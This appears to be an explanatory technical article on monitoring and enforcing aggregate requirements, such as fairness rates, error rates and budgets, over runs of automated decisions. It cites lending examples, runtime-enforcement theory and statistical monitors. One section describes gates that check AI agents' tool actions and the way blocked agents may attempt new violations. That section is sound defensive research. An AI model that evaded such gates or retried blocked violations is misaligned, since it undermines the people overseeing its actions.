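# Enforcing requirements that hold over many decisions

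## What kind of requirement exists only over many decisions?

An aggregate requirement is one that a decision-making system meets or fails depending on many decisions together, through a rate, an average or a total. For example, most applications for US mortgages go through automated underwriting systems, which are programs from institutions such as Fannie Mae that recommend approving or denying a loan. The programs use financial information such as credit history, debts and savings, and fair-lending rules bar them from using race or neighborhood, so a lender can defend each recommendation on financial grounds. Taken together, though, the recommendations differ between racial groups. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 and estimated that lenders who followed the programs' recommendations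 would still have denied Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than White applicants.

Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. Economists disagree about how much of this gap comes from unequal treatment. Bhutta and colleagues found a remaining gap of 2 percentage points among applicants with similar credit scores, debts and other recorded traits, and they argue that even this overstates discrimination by lenders. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of over 30 million applications from 2018 to 2024, puts the remaining gap at 7.8 points, but it relies on public records, which omit credit scores. Nobody disputes the overall gap, which can be found only by comparing many applications.

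An input that looks neutral can create such a gap. The student lender Earnest once scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the state's case against the company in 2025, this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million.

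Group statistics like these are one of three main kinds of aggregate requirement. The second is an error rate. For example, a hospital may require that a program for reading X-rays miss at most 2% of fractures over a year. The third is a budget, a fixed total of money, computation or estimated risk that the actions of a run may use up. A lender that accepted too few members of one group in March can accept more in April and bring the rate back, but once a run exceeds its budget, later actions can't undo the excess. A single purchase can break a budget if it costs more than the whole sum, but more often the budget runs out through many small purchases, none of which can be singled out as the mistake.

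### Group fairness as counts

Suppose a run of decisions has finished. Let a be the number of applicants from group A and a₁ the number of those whom the system accepted, and let b and b₁ be the same counts for group B. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, write three standard measures in terms of such counts:

- Demographic parity gap: |a₁/a − b₁/b|, the difference between the two acceptance rates.
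- Disparate impact ratio: (a₁/a) ÷ (b₁/b), one acceptance rate divided by the other.
- Equal opportunity gap: |a₁′/a′ − b₁′/b′|, where the primed counts include only people who truly qualify, for instance those who would repay a loan.

Suppose a lender has 100 loan applicants, 50 each from groups A and B, and accepts 30 from A and 20 from B. The demographic parity gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The disparate impact ratio is 1.5, or 0.67 with the smaller rate on top, the form that the US four-fifths rule compares with 0.8. Suppose also that 25 of the applicants from A and 20 of those from B would have repaid, and that the lender accepted 20 and 16 of these. It then accepted 80% of the applicants in each group who would have repaid, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. Because the same decisions satisfy equal opportunity but not demographic parity, a requirement has to name its measure before anyone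 can enforce it.

The equal opportunity gap can be hard to compute. Cano and colleagues assume that the truth about each person is known after the decision. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but usually not whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The formulas are also undefined when one group has not appeared, because the rate then has a zero denominator. *Fairness Shields* sets the gap to zero in that case, so a run with no applicants from group B passes automatically.

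### Expected and observed rates

The counts above describe what happened in one run. Much of the research on fair machine learning states the same measures as probabilities, so demographic parity compares the chance of acceptance for an applicant from A with the chance for an applicant from B. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate the difference with coin tosses. One can average the outcomes of the tosses or the coins' probabilities of landing heads, and the two averages can differ, since a fair coin can easily land heads seven times in ten.

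The observed gap between two groups' acceptance rates can exceed 0.1 even when their chances of acceptance are equal. Suppose groups A and B have 50 people each, and everyone has a 0.5 chance of acceptance, with every decision independent of the others. The observed gap exceeds 0.1 whenever the groups' acceptances differ by six or more. To find out how often that happens, add the acceptances in A to the rejections in B. This sum behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and it equals 50 plus the acceptances in A minus the acceptances in B. The gap therefore exceeds 0.1 as often as 100 tosses give at most 44 heads or at least 56, which is about 27% of the time.

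The gap exceeds a stricter limit of 0.05 in about 62% of such runs, and a looser one of 0.2 in about 3.5%. With 200 people in each group, it exceeds 0.1 in only about 4% of runs, and with 500, in about one run in 700. But in a batch the size of a hiring round or a small lender's quarterly decisions, a fair decision-maker can still produce unfair results. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) point out in *Energy Shields for Fairness* that a fair classifier can even produce an arbitrarily biased history of decisions, although the extreme cases are very rare.

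Trained classifiers do worse than the ideal coin. Cano and colleagues ran simulations on four standard datasets about income, credit, marketing and reoffending. They found that 44% of runs of 100 decisions broke the limit on the demographic parity gap, and 65% of runs of 75 decisions broke the limit on the equal opportunity gap. The limits ranged from 0.05 to 0.2, and four of the five training methods aimed at fairness. These figures reflect both chance and real bias, since some of the classifiers had gaps of around 17 percentage points to begin with. Small groups make the problem worse. In the marketing dataset, the protected group makes up 2.6% of the people, so a run of 100 includes two or three of them on average, and a single decision can move their acceptance rate by a half or a third.

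If the aim is to rule out discriminatory treatment, an even lottery seems to wrong nobody, whatever the result. That argument is less convincing when the outcome is itself the aim. *Fairness Shields* uses the example of a customer service team in a bilingual country, which needs speakers of both languages. A fair hiring procedure could still produce a team fluent in only one, which would not meet that need. The argument also doesn't help a company whose regulator looks at last year's record and not at the probabilities behind it.

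### Setting the horizon

Whether a run passes also depends on when someone checks it. The horizon of a requirement is the number of decisions, or the period, it applies to. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways to set it. All four use a record of how well each party has done so far, such as the number of vaccine doses each country has received. Long-term fairness requires this record to be fair only at the end. Periodic fairness requires it to be fair at regular intervals, and anytime fairness after every decision. Bounded fairness requires it to be fair whenever a chosen condition holds, for example each time another million doses have gone out.

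Their vaccine example shows how much the choice matters. A program has 80,000 doses for countries A and B. The cheapest plan sends 20,000 a month to A for two months and then 20,000 a month to B for two months. The running totals are:

| After month | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |

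If the requirement is equal totals, this sequence passes under long-term fairness but fails three of the four monthly checks under periodic fairness. Under bounded fairness, the result depends on the condition that triggers a check. A check after every 80,000 doses finds no violation, while a check after every 40,000 finds the totals at their furthest apart. Sending 10,000 doses a month to each country would pass every monthly check, but would still fail a strict anytime requirement if A's shipment arrived a day before B's.

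The definitions of Alamdari and colleagues yield a score, but someone still has to decide how to combine the checks. The strictest option is to take the worst one. Another is to add up how far each party stands above or below the average at each check. In the first plan, country A is ahead by 10,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 0 doses, a total of 40,000, so the equal finish does not cancel A's head start. This sum does let a later advantage for B make up for an earlier one for A, which the people waiting for vaccines may or may not accept.

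The requirement can also either keep its counts from one check to the next or restart them each time. The periodic fairness of Alamdari and colleagues keeps the whole history, but a company might look at each quarter separately, and the two methods can give opposite results. Cano and colleagues give an extreme example, adapted here to batches of 100. The first batch has one applicant from A and 99 from B, and the system rejects them all. The second has 99 from A and one from B, and the system accepts them all. A and B have equal acceptance rates within each batch, but over both batches A's rate is 99% and B's is 1%.

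Each horizon has a weakness. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out, a single check after T decisions places no constraint on what a system does from decision T + 1 onward. An anytime requirement is hard to meet at the start. After one applicant from each group, both acceptance rates are either 0 or 1, and if each applicant is equally likely to be accepted or rejected, there is a 50% chance that the rates differ by 1. Cano and colleagues therefore apply their requirement only after an initial number of decisions, called a burn-in. They pair this running requirement with one on the limit of the average over an endless run, and the two correspond to safety and liveness in formal verification. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) gradually reduces the weight of older decisions, as a compromise between judging the whole past and judging only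 the present. The system then needs only a bounded memory, however long it runs.

Papers use these terms differently. *Fairness Shields* uses "bounded-horizon" fairness to mean one check after a fixed number of decisions, which Alamdari and colleagues would call long-term. Real obligations often combine several horizons. Earnest's settlement requires it to test its underwriting models for fair lending every year, which is periodic, and again after "trigger events" such as a model update or a credible employee complaint, which is bounded. But the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office did not set a numerical limit on each year's acceptance rates.

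### Monitors, enforcers and shields

A monitor is a program that watches decisions and reports how far a system meets a requirement, without changing anything. An enforcer also watches decisions, but can change the next one so that the system meets the requirement. Each decision it changes is an intervention. A shield is an enforcer that sits between the decision-maker and the world and changes as few decisions as its guarantee allows. Many researchers, including Cano and colleagues, use "enforcer" and "shield" interchangeably.

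In lending or hiring, a classifier takes in the whole application and recommends accepting or rejecting the applicant. The shield receives the applicant's group, the recommendation and the cost of overturning it, then issues the final decision and uses it to update the counts a, a₁, b and b₁. A monitor would receive information from the same process but send nothing back. The shield doesn't need access to the inside of the classifier. The cost can be the same for every intervention, or it can depend on the classifier's confidence, so that it is higher for overturning a clear recommendation than a borderline one.

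In the bilingual team example, suppose the numbers of speakers of the two languages may differ by at most 10% of the team's size. With 11 speakers of language A and 9 of language B, the team is exactly at its limit of 2. The classifier then recommends another speaker of A. Hiring that person would raise the difference to 3, above the new limit of 2.1. The shield has to reject the candidate if the rule applies at all times. But if the rule applies only to a finished team of 50, the shield can allow the hire, because later recommendations may restore the balance without intervention.

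In the strict version, a candidate whom the classifier favored loses the job because of the language they speak. If the groups are racial, this kind of intervention may be unlawful. Bhutta and colleagues note that treating mortgage applicants with identical risk factors differently by race has been illegal in the United States since 1968. A lender there therefore could not simply install a shield that overturns decisions based on race.

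Most work on group fairness intervenes before a model is released. Developers can rebalance the training data, penalize unequal treatment during training, or adjust the finished model's outputs. Each of these methods changes the model once, and the resulting model's decisions don't depend on its earlier ones. In the example of two groups of 50, the chances are already equal, so these methods would have nothing to correct, but 27% of runs would still exceed the limit. A shield can intervene in just those runs because it keeps a running count of decisions. The approaches can also be combined. In the *Fairness Shields* experiments, the median loss of accuracy from shielding was smaller for classifiers already trained for fairness, because they needed fewer interventions.

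## Which of these requirements can be enforced while a system runs?

An enforcer has access to the decisions so far and the one it is about to release, but not to later ones. Whether it can guarantee a requirement depends on when a violation becomes final and which actions the enforcer can stop. Computer scientists first studied this question for security policies, such as rules about which files a program may open. They describe a run as a finite or endless sequence of actions and ask which runs a policy allows.

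### Halting a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analyzed mechanisms that monitor a program and terminate it when its next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. More precisely, a requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning, called a prefix, that no continuation can make acceptable.

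The proof that a runtime mechanism can enforce only safety properties relies on three conditions. The mechanism observes only one run, so the policy has to apply to each run separately. It has no information about later steps, so it must stop a run that is in violation now, even if later steps would have repaired it. If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. One example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the mechanism only has to record whether the program has read a file yet.

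A promise that every user will eventually get access to a printer is not a safety property, because at any moment access may still come. Adding a maximum waiting time turns it into one. But a mechanism that works by halting the program can't enforce a maximum wait in seconds, because time goes on after the program stops. It can enforce a maximum wait in program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps. A lender that must approve at least 100 loans a quarter has the same problem, because the quarter will end even if the lender's software is shut down.

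Schneider also notes that a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy enforces every weaker one too, but stops some runs that the weaker policy would allow. This is useful for aggregate requirements, because sometimes an enforcer can check only the stricter policy.

### Withholding decisions

A lender can hardly stop lending whenever two acceptance rates diverge. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a more flexible enforcer, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require any enforcer to be sound, meaning its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning it leaves runs that already obey the policy unchanged.

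Suppose the demographic parity gap may not exceed 0.1. Four applicants arrive from groups A, B, B and A, and the classifier recommends accepting the first, rejecting the second, accepting the third and rejecting the fourth. Both groups end with an acceptance rate of 50%, but the gap is 1 after the second decision and 0.5 after the third. Three enforcers would handle this differently:

- A halting mechanism stops the run at the second applicant.
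- An edit automaton withholds the second and third decisions and releases them together with the fourth. It changes none of them.
- A shield that must answer each applicant at once accepts the second applicant. It then has to accept the fourth as well, because a rejection would leave A at 50% and B at 100%.

Edit automata work best for requirements where the run returns to an acceptable state. Ligatti and colleagues call a requirement a renewal property if an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. They prove that edit automata can enforce every renewal property that allows the empty run and that a program can check on finite runs. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are many others, such as the rule that a program must complete each transaction it starts.

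The method fails when a run never reaches a point where its actions so far satisfy the requirement. Suppose a policy requires a program to close every file it opens. A program that always opens the next file before closing the last one obeys this policy, but it always has at least one file open, so an edit automaton would withhold its actions forever. In lending, an applicant might wait indefinitely for someone from the other group to restore the balance. Some actions can't be delayed. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, look at the reply and then decide not to send it.

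### Comparing runs

Some requirements concern many runs together. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses response times as an example. The requirement "the mean response time in each run is less than one second" applies to each run separately, while "the mean response time over all runs is less than one second" applies to all the runs together. Suppose a service has ten runs with the same number of requests, and nine have a mean of 0.2 seconds while one has a mean of 3 seconds. The overall mean is 0.48 seconds, so the service meets the second requirement but not the first.

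Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties. No finite set of observations can refute a limit on the mean response time over all runs, because more runs with enough quick responses could always bring the mean down. They note that a maximum response time in every run would be a safety property. It would also be stricter, since it would forbid a single slow response even if the mean stayed within its limit.

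The same distinction separates the two meanings of fairness in the coin example. The observed gap between acceptance rates is a property of one run, and an enforcer can compute it by counting. Whether the chances of acceptance are equal depends on all the runs the system could have produced. A monitor with access only to the outcomes of one run can't verify that the chances are equal without further assumptions, such as that they stay constant.

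A few runs are enough to refute some hyperproperties. If group membership must not affect decisions, two applications that differ only in the applicant's group but get different results prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider show that checking a rule of this type amounts to checking a safety property on several copies of the system running side by side. A lender could therefore test its classifier by submitting each application twice, changing only the applicant's group. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys more general methods for specifying and monitoring such requirements.

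### Caps, running averages and limits

The aggregate requirements from the previous section fall into this scheme according to when a violation becomes final:

| Requirement | When a violation is final | Safety property? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | When the total exceeds the cap | Yes |
| Rate checked once, after a fixed number of decisions | When the remaining decisions can no longer repair it | Yes |
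| Running average, checked after every decision from a starting point on | At the first check outside the target | Yes |
| Limit of the average over an endless run | Never | No |

A spending cap with no refunds is the simplest case, since an enforcer only has to refuse each purchase that would take the total above the cap. If $95 of a $100 cap has been spent, the enforcer refuses a $10 purchase but can still allow a $4 one.

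A rate with a deadline can often be rewritten as a cap. In the bilingual team example, the numbers of speakers of languages A and B in a team of 50 may differ by at most 5. A 27–23 split meets this rule but a 28–22 split does not, so the enforcer only has to prevent a 28th hire for either language. If the first 30 hires include 28 speakers of A, the requirement can no longer be met, even though 20 hires remain.

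A running average can leave its target and return, but returning doesn't undo the violation if the requirement applies after every decision. The running target of Cano and colleagues is therefore a safety property once its burn-in period is over.

Limits on error rates add a difficulty because the enforcer usually can't tell whether a decision is a mistake until later, if ever. A limit on missed fractures, for example, takes the form of a running average, but counting past errors doesn't identify the next decision that would break the limit. The enforcer therefore has to act on an estimate or pass doubtful cases to a person.

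No finite run determines the limit of an average. If a lender accepts its first 1,000 applicants and then alternates between rejecting and accepting, its acceptance rate still tends to 50%, because the effect of the early decisions shrinks to zero as the run grows. Whatever the history, later decisions can therefore still meet or violate a requirement on the limit. Because the requirement can always still be met, it is a liveness property.

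In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can determine the limit of a process's average output without assumptions about the process. Suppose several processes all output 0 at first. One outputs 0 forever, so its average tends to 0. Each of the others switches to 1 at some time k and stays there, so its average tends to 1. A monitor that has observed a million zeros can't rule out a switch at the next step or a billion steps later. If it must report an interval that contains the limit, the interval has to run from 0 to 1, which is useless.

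Withholding decisions doesn't help either, because a limit is not a renewal property. Suppose it were, with a required limit of 0.5. Alternate the decisions between 0 and 1 until the run reaches an acceptable prefix, which must happen because alternating forever would give the required limit. Then add 1s until the average exceeds 0.9, alternate again until the next acceptable prefix, and keep repeating these two steps. The resulting run has infinitely many acceptable prefixes, but its average keeps rising above 0.9, so it does not converge to 0.5. The theorem of Ligatti and colleagues therefore implies that no edit automaton can enforce the limit and also leave every compliant run unchanged.

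An enforcer can nevertheless guarantee a limit that no monitor could confirm by watching, if it is allowed to change runs that already comply. Cano and colleagues mention a trivial shield that makes the decisions alternate whatever the classifier recommends. The average then stays within 1/t of 0.5 after every decision t, which is a safety property stricter than the limit requirement.

### How far one decision can move an average

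Let xₜ be decision number t, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and let μₜ be the average of the first t decisions. The sum of the first t − 1 decisions is (t − 1)μₜ₋₁, so

μₜ = ((t − 1)μₜ₋₁ + xₜ) / t = μₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μₜ₋₁) / t.

Both xₜ and μₜ₋₁ lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and therefore |μₜ − μₜ₋₁| ≤ 1/t. The tenth decision can move the average by at most 0.1 and the thousandth by at most 0.001. For a gap between two groups, t counts only the applicants from the current applicant's own group.

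After only a few decisions, the average can take only a few values, so some targets are impossible to meet. Suppose the acceptance rate must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. After four decisions, the only possible averages are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so even an enforcer that controlled all four decisions would fail. Five decisions allow an average of 0.6, and six allow 0.667. After seven, the target is impossible again, since 4/7 is about 0.571 and 5/7 is about 0.714.

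The average after t decisions is between L and U only if the number of acceptances is between Lt and Ut. If that range contains a whole number at every check, an enforcer can pass every check by keeping the number of acceptances at Lt, rounded up. This number grows by 0 or 1 with each decision, so the enforcer can always match it. For the target of 0.6 to 0.7, the range always contains a whole number from the eighth decision on, so a burn-in that exempts the first seven decisions makes the requirement enforceable.

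Cano and colleagues give a simpler rule with a somewhat stronger condition. The enforcer chooses a value p, accepts the next applicant if the average so far is at most p, and rejects otherwise. Let d be the number of acceptances minus pt, where t is the number of decisions so far. It starts at 0. The enforcer accepts only when d is 0 or less, which raises d by 1 − p, so d never exceeds 1 − p. It rejects only when d is positive, which lowers d by p, so d never falls below −p. The average differs from p by d/t, which is at most 1/t in size.

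A requirement can be enforced if the target at time t contains every possible average within 1/t of p. With p = 0.65 and a target of 0.6 to 0.7, this condition holds from the twentieth decision on, because 1/20 is 0.05. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since enforcement can already start at the eighth decision.

These rules prove that enforcement is possible, but they would make poor shields. Suppose a classifier already accepts 65% of applicants, independently of the past. The rule with p = 0.65 also accepts 65%, but it ignores the classifier's recommendations, so it overturns about 45% of them (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65). Cano and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is not designed to limit interventions.

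Enforcement is easier if the enforcer can set the chance of acceptance and the requirement concerns the average chance. A chance can be a fraction, so an enforcer can set each one to 0.65 and meet the target from the first decision. In this case, Cano and colleagues require only that the targets at different times have some value in common. The observed acceptance rate can still fall outside the target by luck.

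### Guarantees at one moment and at all moments

Many enforcers can guarantee success only with high probability, and this guarantee can be pointwise or anytime. Let δ be the tolerated probability of failure, for example 5%. Under a pointwise guarantee, the average has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being in its target at each moment, considered separately. Under an anytime guarantee, which Cano and colleagues call uniform, the average has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being in its target at every moment of the run.

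An anytime guarantee is stronger than a pointwise one. If twelve monthly checks each have an independent 5% risk of failure, the probability of passing all twelve is only 0.95¹², or about 54%. The probability is higher if failures tend to coincide. In the extreme case, 5% of runs fail every check and the rest pass them all, so a pointwise guarantee is also an anytime one. Cano and colleagues write that a pointwise guarantee makes an error almost certain over an endless run, which is true if every moment has the same independent risk, but not in general.

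A designer can obtain an anytime guarantee by dividing the tolerated risk among the checks. If the total is 5% and there are twelve checks, each gets about 0.42%. In an endless run the shares have to shrink, for instance 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. Dividing the risk makes the requirement at each check harder to meet. A pointwise guarantee may be enough if a regulator fixes the date of an inspection in advance, but not if someone can search the whole record for its worst day.

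### Enforcement for AI agents

AI agents that use tools can send emails, move money and edit files, often with no way to undo the result. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) adapts the classical theory to programs that check each such action before it happens and allow it, block it or replace it with another. Ray calls these programs gates.

The first result assumes that a gate can correctly check facts such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. Under that assumption, a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognize which prefixes are still acceptable. The policy must be a safety property because any other policy forbids some run in which every prefix could still have continued into an allowed run. A transparent gate has to allow each step of that run, so it allows the whole run.

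Gates are weaker than edit automata because they can't withhold actions and release them later. For example, a policy might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate has to decide at once. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run that would have complied. Ray shows that letting a gate decide randomly or substitute other actions doesn't remove this limit.

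Memory matters more for aggregate requirements than for most security rules. Schneider accepted that some safety properties need an ever-growing memory, for example to store a running sum, but expected real policies to need little. An agent with a daily limit on transfers to each recipient needs a counter for every recipient, and there may be any number of recipients. Ray's model handles this by attaching counters to names as they appear.

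Developers can also analyze a set of rules with caps before using it, for instance to find out whether it would ever block anything. Ray proves that an algorithm can always answer this question using memory that is polynomial in the size of the rules (the complexity class PSPACE). The counters only go up, and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number, so the algorithm can ignore further increases once a counter passes its cap. It also has to follow only one recipient to find a violation.

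No algorithm can answer the question in every case if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Comparing two growing counters can have the same effect. A running acceptance rate compares acceptances with total decisions, so it falls outside the class that Ray shows to be analyzable. A rate over a fixed number of decisions falls inside that class when it reduces to caps, as with the team of 50. These results limit only the analysis of rules in advance, and checking a running average during a run still takes just one division.

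Other policies depend on judgments that a program can get wrong, such as whether an email contains personal information. For these, Ray offers a statistical guarantee instead of certainty. To keep the probability of any violation in a run of H actions below δ, developers can set the gate to miss at most a fraction δ/H of violations. For 20 actions and a tolerated risk of 5%, the gate can miss at most 0.25% of violations. The guarantee assumes that the violations used to set the gate resemble those that occur in use, and an attacker can deliberately make them differ.

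A gate can also satisfy the guarantee by blocking everything. Ray tested 23 AI models as judges on 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. At a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the procedure made every judge block everything. The small sample explains much of this, since the standard formula needs at least 19 known violations to certify a 5% miss rate, and half of the 35 goals gives only 17 or 18. At a tolerated miss rate of 10%, a gate based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

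Blocking can also change what an agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate, but after a blocked action, one stops safely and the other attempts a new violation. A developer can't tell from records of ungated runs which system they have, or how many interventions it will need. Gates also changed later behavior in tests with a real agent. In 389 tasks that Ray ran both with and without a gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it.

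## How can a running system be checked before all its decisions are in?

An enforcer can calculate the exact acceptance rates so far by counting past decisions. But whether it should intervene often depends on what the classifier will do next. Suppose group A's rate is 10 percentage points above group B's halfway through a quarter. The gap will probably shrink on its own if both groups have the same chance of acceptance, but if the classifier favors A, the gap probably won't shrink and the enforcer should start correcting early. The gap alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because small groups often show a gap of that size by chance.

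The enforcer therefore needs an estimate of the probabilities, with an error bar. Existing shields tend not to include one. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* that the method of *Fairness Shields* requires precise knowledge of the probabilities. Cano and colleagues list combining monitors with shields as future work.

### Error bars and repeated checks

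The simplest case is a coin whose chance of heads never changes. After t tosses, the estimate is the share of heads so far. Cano and colleagues give two formulas for the half-width of the interval around it, where δ is the tolerated chance of error and ln is the natural logarithm:

- Valid at a single time: √( ln(2/δ) / (2t) )
- Valid at all times at once: √( 1.1 × (2 ln(π ln(t)/√6) + ln(2/δ)) / t )

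With δ = 5% and 1,000 decisions, ln 40 is about 3.69, so the single-time formula gives a half-width of √(3.69 / 2,000), or 0.043. In the anytime formula, the term 2 ln(π ln(t)/√6) is about 4.36, so the half-width is √(1.1 × (3.69 + 4.36) / 1,000), or 0.094. If the system has accepted 60% of applicants, the single-time interval runs from about 56% to 64% and the anytime interval from about 51% to 69%. The anytime interval needs about 5,000 decisions to become as narrow as the single-time one is at 1,000.

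A confidence sequence is a series of intervals built so that, with a stated probability, every one of them contains the true value. Ordinary confidence intervals don't give this guarantee, because each new check is another chance to miss the true value. If someone checks a textbook 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points as the data grow, the chance of at least one miss is about 19%. A miss can be a false alarm that leads an enforcer to overturn a fair classifier's decisions.

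If checking never stops, a miss is certain to happen eventually, as Henzinger and colleagues prove for a fair coin. The single-time interval shrinks like 1/√t, but the largest swings of the average shrink slightly more slowly, like √(ln ln t / t), so they eventually fall outside the interval. At δ = 5%, the proof relies on what happens after more than 10¹⁷ tosses, but the 19% risk from ten looks matters much sooner.

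One way to build an anytime interval is to divide the tolerated risk among all decisions, with a share proportional to 1/t² for decision t. The formula of Cano and colleagues uses a more economical method called stitching. It cuts time into blocks of geometrically growing length and gives each block one share of the risk. A million decisions contain only about 20 doublings, so the method needs far fewer shares. The half-widths at δ = 5% are:

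| Decisions | Single-time | Anytime, risk divided by decision | Anytime, stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.259 | 0.282 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.095 | 0.094 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0032 |

Stitching only starts to help at around 1,000 decisions, so a small lender would gain nothing from it.

Comparing two groups makes the error bars wider. With 500 applicants from each group and half of the risk assigned to each, the error on the gap is ±0.13 if the bound must hold at a single time and ±0.27 if it must hold at all times. At ±0.27, a monitor could hardly distinguish a gap of 0.25 from no gap. Narrowing the anytime interval to ±0.05 takes nearly 17,000 applicants per group. Henzinger and colleagues pair applicants from A and B and average the differences, which slightly reduces the single-time error in this example, from 0.13 to 0.12.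 The gain is larger for measures with more terms.

### Stopping an audit early

An outside auditor may have to pay for each query to a system, and would like to stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) test whether the gap between two acceptance rates exceeds 0.05. After each query, their procedure finds two pairs of rates: the pair that makes the data most likely among those that exceed the limit, and the pair that does so among those that comply with it. It reports a violation if the data are at least 16 times as likely under the violating pair as under the compliant one, and compliance if they are at least 4.75 times as likely under the compliant pair.

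They tested this on classifiers that predict income from US census data, with men and women as the groups, 20 audits per classifier and at most 4,000 queries per audit. When the demographic parity gap was about 0.17, every audit found the violation, after about 200 queries on average. When the gap was about 0.09, audits took about 2,400 queries on average, and 25% to 30% were inconclusive. Equal opportunity violations were even harder to detect. For two classifiers on one dataset, with equal opportunity gaps of about 0.08, 70% to 80% of audits were inconclusive. This measure counts only people with high incomes, and that test set had only 3,362 of them.

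Access to the classifier's internal scores reduced the average number of queries from 2,349 to 708 in one case. But the audit that uses these scores compares their averages, which can differ between groups even when acceptance rates don't. The stopping thresholds also come from a simpler type of test and carry no exact error guarantee here. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits wrongly rejected one compliant classifier in 2 of 20 runs. The nominal error rate was 5%, but 20 runs are too few to show that the true rate is higher.

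Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer audits that remain valid even if the results are checked continuously. The audits track an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system treats the groups differently, at odds that would be fair if it treated them equally. Under equal treatment, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, so an auditor can stop and report unequal treatment whenever the gambler gets there.

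### Processes that change

The coin formulas above all assume that the chance of heads stays fixed. Cano and colleagues show what can go wrong when it changes, using a two-coin example adapted here to lending. A bank has a lenient loan officer who accepts 90% of applicants and a strict one who accepts 10%. They take turns handling all the applications, swapping once every 10,000 applications on average. In the long run, the bank accepts half of its applicants. But there is a 90% chance that the first 1,000 applications all go to the same officer. If that is the lenient one, the acceptance rate will be near 0.9, and even the anytime interval will run from about 0.81 to 0.99, so the monitor will wrongly report with high confidence that the process is biased.

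Henzinger and co-authors developed three monitors for processes that change. Two of the monitors model the system as a Markov chain, a process whose probability of moving to each state is fixed and depends only on the current state. In lending, the states might be "applicant from A," "accepted" and "repaid."

The monitor for observed chains sees every state, which in the example includes the officer on duty. Each return to a state works like another toss of the same coin, so the monitor can count what happened after each visit and apply the usual formulas. It can estimate each officer's acceptance rate and the chance of a swap, which doesn't have to be known in advance. It must assume that the probabilities never change and that the process keeps returning to every state.

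The monitor for hidden chains has access only to some labels, such as the applicant's group and the decision. It also assumes that the process has run long enough to settle into its long-run behavior, and it must be given an upper limit τ on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the process's starting state hardly matters. The single-time half-width for a simple acceptance rate is then √(9τ ln(2/δ) / (2t)). This is 3√τ times the half-width for a fixed coin, so the monitor needs 9τ times as many decisions for the same precision. For the two loan officers, τ is about 3,500, so getting the error down to ±0.043 would take about 31 million applications instead of 1,000.

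This prevents the premature verdict only if the limit on the mixing time is correct. That limit has to come from knowledge of the bank. A short record can't confirm it, because a bank that has never swapped officers produces the same record as one that is about to swap them.

The third monitor can handle probabilities that change, as long as it can calculate each change. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues explain it in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* with a coin whose chance of heads rises by a known amount after each head and falls by the same amount after each tail. Only the starting chance is unknown. The monitor counts heads as 1 and tails as 0, subtracts the accumulated change from each outcome, and averages the results to estimate the starting chance. It then adds the accumulated change back to estimate the current chance. Suppose the step is 0.05 and the tosses give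 three heads and then a tail. The adjusted outcomes are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and −0.15, which average 0.675. The chance had risen by 0.15 before the fourth toss, so the estimate for that toss is 0.825, while the plain average of the outcomes is 0.75.

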